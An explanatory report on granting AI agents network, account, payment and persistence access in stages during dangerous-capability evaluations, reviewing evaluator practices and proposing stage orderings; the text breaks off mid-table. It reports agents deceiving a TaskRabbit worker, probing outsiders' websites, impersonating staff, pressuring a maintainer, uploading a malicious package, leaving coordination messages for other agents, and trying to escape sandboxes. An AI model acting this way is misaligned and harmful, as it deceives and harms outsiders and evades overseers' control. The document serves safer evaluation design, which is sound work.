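# Staged access in tests of dangerous AI agent capabilities: network, accounts, payments and persistence

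## What affordances are, and why evaluators grant them in stages

In staged access, an evaluator first tests an AI agent in a sealed environment, then widens its access to the real world step by step. Each step adds something the agent can do outside the test: reach the internet, open accounts, spend money, or keep working after a test ends. The evaluator takes the next step only if the results so far meet conditions set in advance.

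In 2026, AI agents acted on real systems belonging to outsiders while being tested by the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a similar admission from Meta. Since then, everyone who runs such tests has urgently needed to decide how much access to grant, and when.

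### An agent and its test

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called a harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output over many steps. The harness gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and returns the results of each action. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed, defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as a task unfolds and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the score reflects both.

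A capture-the-flag task, a common exercise in computer security, shows how the parts work together. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model receives a fictional scenario, learns that a secret (the "flag") is stored on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method works. An evaluator might build two virtual computers on a private network, give the agent control of one, and store a random string of characters on the other. The harness sends the model its instructions, and the model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the machines on the network. The harness runs the command and sends back the output. They repeat this until the agent submits a string or runs out of budget. A short program then checks whether a submitted string matches the stored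 one.

Each attempt at a task is a run, and the complete record of its commands, outputs and reasoning is its transcript. Models vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat the task. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the runs are independent, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. A company selling the agent cares about the 42%, but an evaluator worried about attackers cares about the 98%, because an attacker can try again.

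The two virtual computers form a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's commands take effect. The model itself can run elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, its open-source testing framework, sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. The sandbox limits what those commands can affect but does not change the model's skill. AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation: tooling (which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out into the computer underneath) and network (which outside systems it can contact).

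Tasks like this one are capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". If a model refuses the task or gives up early, evaluators learn little about its ability, so they work on elicitation, which means using better instructions, better tools, more computing time or anything else that brings out the model's full ability.

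### Affordance, capability and propensity

An affordance is something the agent's environment lets it do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research) defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world". Its standard example is internet access. In the capture-the-flag task, the agent's affordances are a command line on one computer and a connection to a second.

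Sharkey and colleagues then divide capability into three nested sets. Absolute capabilities cover everything a system could do given any affordances whatever. Contextual capabilities cover what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities add what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. In symbols:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

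If a model knows how to browse the web but has no connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. Their example of a reachable capability is adding two six-digit numbers, which a model cannot do on its own but can do by browsing to an online calculator. Opening the network expands the model's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

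The affordances that matter to a tester are all those an agent can reach, including any the evaluator didn't grant. Granted affordances are the access the evaluator chooses to give the agent. The agent may also acquire others through a flaw in the sandbox, a configuration mistake or its own actions. For example, an agent given only a web browser might register for a free email account that nobody intended it to have. A list of granted affordances therefore doesn't fully describe a test.

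*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are the actions an agent is authorised to take. For instance, an agent may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. If the prompt forbids posting but no technical control blocks it, the agent still has that affordance, and the evaluator is relying on the agent to comply.

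Whether a model complies with a request is a matter of propensity, which is how often, under stated conditions, it does something it is able to do. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It usually refused requests for harmful content, which showed its propensity, but produced such content when users found ways around the refusals, which showed its capability. Stix and colleagues define capability as a model's behaviour under ideal conditions and propensity as its behaviour under real deployment conditions.

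Affordances also matter when evaluators measure propensity, because they change the agent's options. An agent stuck on a hard task in a sealed sandbox can keep trying or give up. With an internet connection, it can also search for a published solution, ask a stranger for help or attack another machine that might hold the answer. Evaluators can't tell from a hundred well-behaved runs in the sandbox how often the agent would do these things if it had internet access.

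The literature uses "affordance" and "capability" in different ways. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a governance framework for agents, counts tools and system design as affordances but treats the actions they make possible, such as running code, as capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example of an affordance, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight. The narrower meaning, access to something in the environment, is more useful for planning a test because an evaluator can switch access on and off.

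### Realism against safety

A closed test may understate what a model could do in the world. Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and rent computers, and an agent without that access may fail only because it lacks a file. Evaluators cannot simply put everything the agent needs in the sandbox because, as AISI notes, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need during a complex task. Singapore AISI says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and mentions giving models access to tools as one remedy.

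AISI tested with an open connection because it wanted to measure what models can do under conditions matching those of a capable human attacker, according to its *Incident Report*. Developers use these results to decide which protections a model needs before release, so if a test misses an ability, they may release the model without the matching protection.

An open test, by contrast, may harm people who have no part in it before anyone knows what the model can do. To judge whether access is safe, the evaluator needs an estimate of the model's ability, but getting a good estimate requires giving the model access. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against the risks it introduces.

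The balance also shifts with each generation of models. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced. It used to give internet access by default, and now treats it as something that needs a justification.

Evaluators often remove some of a model's safeguards, which sharpens the conflict. Commercial AI products usually have several safeguards, including training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and separate filters, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous use. OpenAI (2026) ran its cybersecurity tests without production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability, and AISI switches off developers' classifiers for the same reason. Some tests go further and use "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse.

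The reason for doing so is that safeguards fail. Singapore AISI cites a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems. If a determined user can get past a model's refusals, a test in which the model only refuses does not measure its underlying ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code also requires developers who sign it to use elicitation that minimises underestimates and matches the capabilities of people who might misuse the model.

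When evaluators test an agent without its safeguards, they have to rely on containment instead. Anthropic says such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." An evaluator who disables the filters and opens the network in the same test removes two protections at once.

### The four affordances

Four kinds of access matter most here. Network access lets the agent's commands reach machines that the evaluator does not own, so an error or an attack can harm strangers. Account creation gives the agent an identity on other people's services, which it can use to publish material, send messages and pass for a person. Payment lets it buy things it could not get for free, such as computing power or a phone number, and exposes someone to financial loss. Persistence lets its work outlast a run, through saved notes, programs left running or other agents that take over, so ending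 the run may no longer stop the activity.

These affordances are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic has documented an agent that needed an email address to get an account on one service, seemed to need a phone number to get the email address, and needed money to get the phone number. Payments can also lead to persistence. Singapore AISI points to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Persistence, in turn, increases what agents can do with their other resources. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that shared notes allowed agents in separate evaluations to pool their work and computing power, well beyond what a single agent might have achieved. Evaluators who grant one kind of access therefore have to consider which others come with it.

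### The basic procedure

A stage is a fixed set of affordances under which a batch of runs takes place. Before the batch starts, the evaluator writes two things down. The gate states what the results must show before the next stage opens. The stop criteria state which events, or how many of them, end a run, a stage or the whole evaluation. The evaluator then carries out the runs, reads the transcripts and network records, and compares them with what was on paper. Three decisions are possible:

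- Open the next stage, if the results meet the gate.
- Hold at the present stage, if the results are unclear or the set-up proved faulty, and repair it or collect more runs.
- Stop, if a stop criterion has occurred.

In the capture-the-flag example, the first stage might have no outside connection, and the second might allow downloads from a short list of approved sites. Evaluators need to write down how they will judge the results before they run the test, because afterwards they can interpret almost any result generously, especially when a release date is near.

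Related fields already work in stages. Singapore AISI compares field tests of AI systems with clinical drug trials, which begin with limited, controlled tests and expand gradually to uncover side effects. The comparison is useful but limited, because drug trial volunteers have consented, while the owner of a website that an agent stumbles upon has not, and because an agent, unlike a drug, may acquire access that nobody granted. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit for every decision that expands a system's affordances, with release first to trusted researchers and later to the public. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers the most advanced models, has developers set in advance the level of risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they add protections and assess the risk again. The chapter also lists a change in affordances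 as one possible trigger for a new, lighter evaluation. Both texts are mainly about developing and releasing models, but their reasoning applies equally within a test.

The procedure assumes that behaviour at one stage is evidence about behaviour at the next, and this assumption can be challenged. An agent that captures the flag in a sealed sandbox has shown that it can break into that kind of machine. An agent that fails may lack the skill, or it may only lack a tool that network access could supply. A low score therefore makes a wider stage look safe, but it is also the result most likely to underestimate the agent. A gate that requires only low scores would let through the agents whose abilities the closed test had missed. It should also require evidence about how well the evaluators elicited the agent's abilities, how sound the containment is, and how the agent behaved during its runs.

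## The precedents: what evaluators already limit, and how

Evaluators were limiting agents' access by 2023, before anyone wrote rules for expanding it in stages. In the earliest tests, a person controlled the agent's contact with the outside world. Evaluators later used software to enforce many of the limits, and in August 2026 AI developers began to set conditions on how outsiders may test their models.

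### Human helpers in 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team, which later became the independent organisation METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI described the best-known episode in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

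ARC Evals had no suitable browsing tool at the time, so a researcher carried out GPT-4's browsing instructions and told it what the pages showed. The researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone in conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could find and hire a helper unaided. The arrangement let the researcher refuse any step, but it did little to protect the worker, who did not know that the customer was a machine.

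Later in 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, described a more formal procedure from the same team. They built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks. The tasks covered parts of what they call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an agent makes money, uses it to get more computing power, installs itself on new machines, and changes strategy when a plan fails.

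The agents could run commands on a virtual machine, and three of the four could also hand work to a web-browsing agent. Agents often failed to register with services such as email providers, so the evaluators supplied login details for most tasks and tested account creation in only some. They provided an account with Twilio, a service that lets software make phone calls, for one task and an account with Amazon's cloud computing service for others. For a phishing task, in which the agent had to trick a student into revealing a university password, they provided an email account and a debit card. Another task tested persistence. The agent had to write a script that would start it again whenever its virtual machine restarted.

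A human overseer watched each run and could intervene. When an action would affect the real world, the overseer checked that it was safe and appropriate before letting it go ahead. Occasionally the overseer blocked the action and made up its result. Overseers generally intercepted messages to real people, a protection the TaskRabbit worker had lacked. In the phishing task, the target was a real student who had agreed to be included, but the overseers planned to redirect any phishing email to their own addresses and write the student's replies themselves. Each task had written instructions on how to set up the environment, what to simulate and how to score the outcome.

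If the overseer simulates the student's replies, a run can show whether an agent can research a target and compose a plausible message, but not how often real students would fall for it. The overseers also replaced refusals to keep agents going. When a model refused part of a task, they substituted a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". They did this ten times in one phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. That was reasonable in a capability evaluation, but it makes the transcripts weak evidence of what the agent would have done if left alone. An evaluator who wants to measure conduct as well as skill needs some runs without such edits.

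Checking actions by hand also takes a lot of staff time as tests grow. Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Some of those runs last for hundreds of turns. If an evaluator has 1,000 runs of 200 actions each, and a person needs ten seconds to approve an action, reviewing them all takes about 556 hours, or almost eight people working without a break for 72 hours. Reviewing only the actions that affect the outside world would take much less time, but something other than the reviewer would have to pick them out.

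### Levels of difficulty in 2024

Two schemes from 2024 introduced levels and milestones, though both used them to measure skill. In March, METR published an example protocol for judging whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously. It sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level *L* holds tasks of between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes, so tasks at Level 0 take one to four minutes, and those at Level 6, the highest, take roughly 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the agent's success rates within each level and adds the averages together. The total, also called *L*, converts into a time horizon *H*, measured in hours:

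*H* = 4^*L* / 60

An agent that completes every task at the three lowest levels and none above them has a total of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes. METR offered one hour as a very conservative cut-off. Below it, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a version with up to four times the effective computing power, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

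These thresholds govern what a developer may do with a model once testing is over. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 makes the tasks longer but gives the agent no new access. Parts of the protocol would still help an evaluator decide when to open the next stage. METR wanted rules that developers could specify ahead of time and outsiders could check. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% confidence interval includes that threshold, the evaluator must either repeat the tasks until the interval falls below it or treat the model as having crossed it. METR also wanted someone to read the transcripts of runs that fell short of full marks, to make sure that a broken task or tool had not caused the failure.

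METR saw a weakness in its own approach. When a model crosses a threshold, the sensible response is often to pause and design better tests, but a developer under pressure could design them to get the answer it wants. Similarly, an evaluator whose agent fails to qualify for the open internet could rewrite the conditions and try again, so any change to the conditions needs outside scrutiny.

Google DeepMind measured partial success more finely. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested the company's Gemini models on self-proliferation, meaning an agent's ability to acquire resources and spread without human help. They divided each task into milestones, so an agent that failed overall still received credit for the steps it completed. They also measured, in bits of information, how much help a human expert had to give before the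 agent finished the task. An expert who picks one of eight equally likely suggestions supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. AISI returned to the subject in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests of replication abilities.

Measuring how much help an agent needs is useful when evaluators decide what access to give it, because two agents that both score zero on a pass-or-fail test can be very different. One may need constant direction, while the other needs a single hint that it could find online. The second agent is far more likely to succeed once it has network access.

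### Isolation levels in software

AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, together with a protocol for deciding how much isolation an evaluation needs. The protocol classifies isolation along the three axes described earlier: tooling, host and network. An evaluator can therefore restrict one without restricting the others. For example, an agent might be free to run any code on a strongly isolated machine with no outside connection.

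The toolkit has three parts for building such environments. One uses Docker Compose, a common way to run several containers together, and is meant for getting started quickly. Containers are software packages that run separately but normally share the core of one operating system, the kernel. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages larger groups of containers and can start or stop them as demand changes. For high-risk evaluations, AISI provides a tool based on Proxmox, which runs complete virtual machines. These isolate the agent more strongly because each has its own kernel.

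AISI intended senior responsible owners and technical leads to choose the protections case by case. At the time, it worried mainly that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it described defences against models that attack their sandboxes as a subject of research. By June 2026 AISI had also released an Engineering Playbook, a guide to building the systems that evaluations run on, with a section on matching containment to the risk of the work.

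Evaluators with a good classification still have to choose a setting. AISI's classification had a network axis, yet AISI acknowledged in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that internet access was still standard in its cyber testing in the summer of 2026. None of the three axes specifically covers accounts or money. A sealed network keeps an agent from registering for a service or buying anything, but once the network is open, the evaluator needs another way to let the agent read a web page without filling in a form on it.

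METR has built more detailed network settings into Hawk, the software platform on which it runs evaluations. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, every sandbox starts with no internet access, and Hawk has two isolation levels, strict and standard. At the strict level, only the evaluator can grant access, either to named sites or to the whole internet. If the evaluator has granted none and a task's configuration includes some, Hawk will not start the task. If the evaluator has named sites, that list replaces the task's own, and all other sites stay blocked without an error message. At the standard level, the task's configuration determines what the agent can reach.

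Under the strict settings, the evaluator has to list each site by its exact name, since Hawk rejects patterns that would cover a family of addresses. Individual tasks in a batch can have a stricter level than the rest but never a looser one. Hawk will not run a strict evaluation if one of the level's controls is unavailable, so an evaluator cannot end up with weaker protection without noticing. Elsewhere, METR's documentation says that the credentials for calling the model stay out of the agent's environment.

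Several model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR therefore advises evaluators to treat enabling these tools as granting network access, and to leave them off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is specifically about them. An evaluator who checks only the sandbox could believe the agent has no internet access while it is searching the web.

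METR also says that these settings restrict what an agent can reach but don't check what it does within those limits. When the risk is high, it recommends that a person review the agent's tool calls live and be able to end the run if the agent goes beyond its task. This restores the overseer used in 2023, but only for the riskiest runs. Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that shuts it down at once.

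Hawk is the closest precedent so far to staged network access, because it has settings for no internet, a few named sites and the whole internet. However, it has no rule for moving between them. The evaluator chooses a setting according to what the task needs, and the agent does not have to show anything at one setting before it gets the next.

### The rules of August 2026

Developers began to write such conditions after agents under test had acted on outsiders' systems. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) promised on 4 August to review its approach to third-party testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions, and clarify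 who must be told when something goes wrong. OpenAI also planned to bring together AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

This list named subjects but did not yet set rules for any of them. It does treat internet access as something a tester requests and OpenAI assesses, which is a change from leaving it on by default. The list omits accounts, although in one of the incidents that prompted it, an agent registered accounts with outside services.

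Irregular announced an open white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular wants to keep controlled internet access, which it considers critical at times for realism. Based on its own investigation, it wants evaluators and developers to jointly document each test's set-up and assumptions, and to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. It also wants evaluators to check before each run that a scenario's fictional company names do not match real websites, since people register new domains all the time.

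Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) goes further and sets out specific practices. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The practices apply in full when such a partner runs cyber-related evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. They do not apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic singles out cyber evaluations because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

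The default is a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the API the harness uses to call the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic had found that it was relying largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration, when it needed several.

Before the runs begin, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, internet access stays off, and a second sandbox should ideally surround the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and a model that escapes once in a thousand attempts would probably not escape in ten trials.

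The tester must also confirm that the challenge can be solved in principle, both for good test design and for safety. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish, and some of these take them outside the test environment.

Every prompt then has to state the scope of the exercise, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid statements such as "You do not have internet access", which can turn out to be false. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt whether the systems they reached were real. An instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open by mistake.

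Rules about accounts, spending and anything that should not outlast the run also fit naturally in the scope statement, since they concern permitted actions. Anthropic does not say what those rules should be. A ban in the prompt limits only what the agent is allowed to do, so something else has to stop the action if the agent ignores the ban.

That is the job of the monitor, which follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. The tester gives it the scope of the exercise, and if the agent goes beyond that scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the run. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a similar system that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs. In 2023 a person decided whether an action could go ahead, whereas here software decides and the person finds out afterwards. Automation makes thousands of runs manageable, but the protection then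 depends on how well the monitor judges the agent's behaviour.

Telling permitted actions from forbidden ones is hard when the test itself consists of attacks. Irregular reports that most existing monitoring tools flag most of what an agent is supposed to do in a cyber evaluation, because it looks like hacking. A useful monitor has to distinguish between using a technique against a permitted machine and using the same technique against a forbidden one.

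Under Anthropic's rule on internet access, if an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt runs" in which the model acts outside its declared scope. Access therefore depends on the evaluators' ability to catch and stop the agent. The rule sets no requirement for how the agent behaved while the network was closed. Anthropic gives no figure for what counts as reliable and mentions no intermediate step, such as a list of approved sites.

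Evaluators would struggle to meet that condition by watching ordinary runs. Irregular found that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that 1,000 independent runs would contain even one incident. A monitor could therefore raise no alarm in all 1,000 runs and still be unable to detect violations. To learn whether it works, evaluators would have to stage violations, count how many it catches, and measure how quickly the run ends.

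Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with these practices in place. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The Australian government's cyber security website has since added guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

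Rules written for cyber evaluations do not cover other tests. In October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events, all involving the company Trajectory Labs, and no access to private data. The danger comes from what an agent can reach, so it makes more sense to base access limits on the affordances it is given than on the subject of the test.

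### Which affordances have stages

In these precedents, network access is the only one of the four affordances with any setting between off and on, and only Anthropic sets a condition for opening it. The 2023 tests handled all four affordances task by task. The evaluators supplied an account or a card when a task needed one and relied on the overseer for the rest. No evaluator in these precedents gives an agent a small budget or a limited account and then raises the limit based on what the agent does.

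The table compares those that set limits on access itself.

| Precedent | Network | Account creation | Payment | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | On, with a person checking actions that affect the real world | On in some tasks; accounts supplied in most | On in the phishing task, through a supplied debit card | On in one task, within the agent's virtual machine |
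| AISI's sandboxing protocol, 2025 | Adjustable, on an axis of its own | No separate axis | No separate axis | No separate axis |
| METR's isolation levels | Graded: none, named sites or the whole internet, with no test results required to move up | Not part of the levels | Not part of the levels | Not part of the levels |
| Anthropic's practices for outside testers, 2026 | Off by default; on if evaluators can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs | Left to the scope written in the prompt | Left to the scope written in the prompt | Left to the scope written in the prompt |

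## Drawing up the stages

"Allowing internet access" could mean letting the agent read one documentation site or letting it send anything to any machine on the internet. An evaluator therefore has to divide each affordance into degrees before writing a sequence of stages. In the table, access widens down each column.

| Degree | Network | Accounts | Payment | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | Reset: each run starts from the same clean state |
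| 1 | Simulated: copies of websites on the evaluator's machines | Mock: sign-ups and logins on simulated services | Play money: a balance in a simulated shop or bank | Private memory: notes that one agent can read in its later runs |
| 2 | Read-only allowlist: the agent can fetch pages from named sites | Supplied: a real account that the tester opened | Capped real money | Shared state: files or notes that several agents can use |
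| 3 | Limited writing: the agent can send certain things to named sites | Created: the agent registers by itself | Uncapped real money | Running unattended: work goes on with nobody watching |
| 4 | Open | | | |

Settings in the same row are not equally dangerous, so an evaluator can't simply open one row at a time. There are 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320 combinations of settings. Going from the least access to the most takes 13 steps of one degree each, and the number of possible orders is

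13! / (4! × 3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,201,200.

### What the degrees allow

The names of the degrees can mislead. On METR's Hawk platform, a strict sandbox can normally send only fetch requests to sites the evaluator lists, with at most one byte of content attached. METR points out that this doesn't limit what an agent can put in the address it requests, or what a site does when it receives the request. An agent could leak a password by including it in a web address. To allow limited writing, the evaluator adds rules that name a site, a type of request and a path. Hawk already applies similar limits to the code-hosting site GitHub, where an agent can download a project but can't upload changes to it.

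For accounts, the tester's control changes most between the last two degrees. A tester who supplies an account has its password, can read what the agent did with the account and can close it. If the agent registers an account itself, it may be the only one with the password.

A play-money test can measure both how the agent behaves and how well a barrier stops its payments. *APort Vault* (2026) tested payment authorisation in a simulated bank at several levels. At the top level, the model had no permission to pay, but the prompt instructed it to call the transfer tool anyway and said that a guard would intercept the call. Results at that level therefore show whether the guard worked, not how easily someone could talk the model into paying. The top level produced 38 times as many outcomes as the restricted levels and would have dominated a combined figure, so the paper does not headline one.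 An evaluator running a play-money stage should report the agent's behaviour and the barrier's strength separately.

AISI's Inspect framework limits persistence by default. According to its guide *Sandboxing*, each sample (one task in a test) gets its own sandbox, which Inspect normally deletes afterwards. An evaluator can also attach the same storage to several containers so that the programs in them share state.

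### Four principles for ordering

Ordering the stages by **reversibility** means starting with the steps that an evaluator can undo. An evaluator can easily delete a sandbox and can usually close an account, but cannot undo the effect of a message that someone has read. The principle works well within a single column of the table but ignores the size of the harm. A five-dollar payment may be unrecoverable but too small to matter. After agents in its July 2026 test acted on GitHub, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what they had left there, but one agent had already used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

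**Exposure of outsiders** ranks steps by how many people who never agreed to the test could suffer from them, so spending the tester's own money comes before posting on a public forum. But this ranking can make closed stages look harmless when they still expose the testers. AISI blocked an agent's connections, except for internal links to language models, and asked it to explore its surroundings. The agent identified AISI, worked out the operator's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. An agent that can keep notes could take such information into a stage where it can send it to someone.

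Stages can be ordered by **ease of observation**, starting with the access that evaluators can watch most closely. In some Hawk configurations, granting full internet access removes the proxy that checks and logs the sandbox's requests. In another, a proxy still records the destination, port and amount of data for each connection. How much an evaluator can see therefore depends on the set-up as well as the degree of access. Outsiders see less, because all of a Hawk installation's sandboxes reach the internet from one shared public address. A website owner who complains can't use that address alone to tell the evaluator which run was responsible.

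Some orders are impossible because some kinds of access depend on others. If mock accounts and play money need at least a simulated network, and real accounts and real money need at least limited write access, 164 of the 320 combinations remain. An agent may also try to fill in missing steps by itself. In one run that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software registry.

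Persistence can also lead to the other kinds of access. AISI warns that if a sandbox can write to a folder on its host computer, a malicious agent could rewrite the test's configuration file and give later runs more privileges. Inspect blocks such folders by default, but the evaluator can override the block.

These principles can conflict. Suppose the next step is either a ten-dollar payment to a company that has agreed to take part, or a comment on a public website from a supplied account. Reversibility favours the comment, which is easier to undo, but exposure favours the payment, which affects only those who have agreed. Both principles favour private memory, but it is hard to observe because a note written in one run may have no effect until a later one. Dependence and exposure also conflict, because evaluators can't learn whether an agent registers honestly on a real service without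 letting it write to one. A mock sign-up page gives them only early, weaker evidence.

When the principles conflict, exposure should usually outweigh reversibility, because testers can accept a loss on their own behalf but not on behalf of strangers. Dependence is a constraint that no preference can override. Observation works best as a minimum requirement, so that the evaluator opens each degree of access only once they can see what the agent does with it.

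A later stage need not expand every kind of access. Hawk can let an agent use a graphics processor in a strict evaluation, but the container using the processor then loses its barrier from the host's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating with other safeguards, such as cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely or having people approve actions. An evaluator can similarly restrict network access slightly in a stage that introduces persistence.

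### Changing one affordance at a time

If an evaluator gives an agent access to accounts and payments at the same time and the agent starts to misbehave, the evaluator can't tell which of them caused it. Changing one affordance at a time, while keeping the model, task, prompt and harness the same, avoids this problem.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) used this approach to study commercial agents. The researchers opened accounts for the experiment, granted a few permissions, and tried each permission under every available setting, such as "ask", "allow" and "deny". They started a fresh session each time so that nothing carried over. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting required it to ask every time. Only the setting had changed, so they could trace the problem to how the product enforced it. They also repeated the surprising results in new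 sessions.

The main objection to opening every degree separately is the time it takes. It requires 14 stages, or 2,800 runs at 200 runs per stage. The runs are feasible, since Irregular completes thousands within a few days, but the 13 reviews between stages take longer. If people need one working day per review to read the results and decide whether to continue, the reviews alone take 13 working days, and the developer may have a new model by then.

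The other objection is that some dangers appear only when an agent has several kinds of access at once. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The combination of an open network and the ability to create accounts gave these agents a shared memory, although AISI describes them as independent.

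A sequence that opens one affordance at a time does eventually reach such combinations, but it can blame the wrong affordance. Suppose that out-of-scope actions occur in 0% of runs with neither posting nor memory, 1% with posting alone, and 6% with both. Memory seems to have added five percentage points. To find out whether memory is dangerous by itself, the evaluator also needs runs with memory alone. Writing *r* for the rate in each condition, the part due to the combination is

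*r*(both) − *r*(posting) − *r*(memory) + *r*(neither).

If the rate with memory alone is 0%, all five percentage points come from the combination. An evaluator who had seen only the first three figures might have banned memory everywhere, including in closed tests where it did no harm.

Testing every combination of four affordances, each either on or off, takes 2⁴ = 16 batches, compared with five when they are added one at a time. On real systems, most of those extra batches would also put outsiders at risk. A sensible compromise is to try the combinations in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and then open real access one affordance at a time. But a simulation can reveal only the dangers its designers made possible. It would have shown agents leaving each other messages only if it had included a public site where they could do so.

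### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below is an untested illustration with invented amounts and durations. The evaluation tests whether an agent can put a small website online through a commercial hosting company and keep it running for 24 hours. This harmless task requires network access, accounts, payments and persistence. The hosting company has agreed to take part. From stage 4 on, each stage keeps the access opened earlier unless the table shows otherwise.

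| Stage | What is open | What is simulated | Question it answers | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed | A command line in a sandbox that resets after each run | Nothing | Can the agent build the website and run it locally? | It breaks out of the sandbox, or identifies its testers |
| 2. Rehearsal | Private notes and runs of up to 24 hours, all inside the sandbox | Internet, hosting company, accounts and money | Can it complete the whole task, and which combinations of access change its conduct? | It finds a gap in the simulation and reaches real systems |
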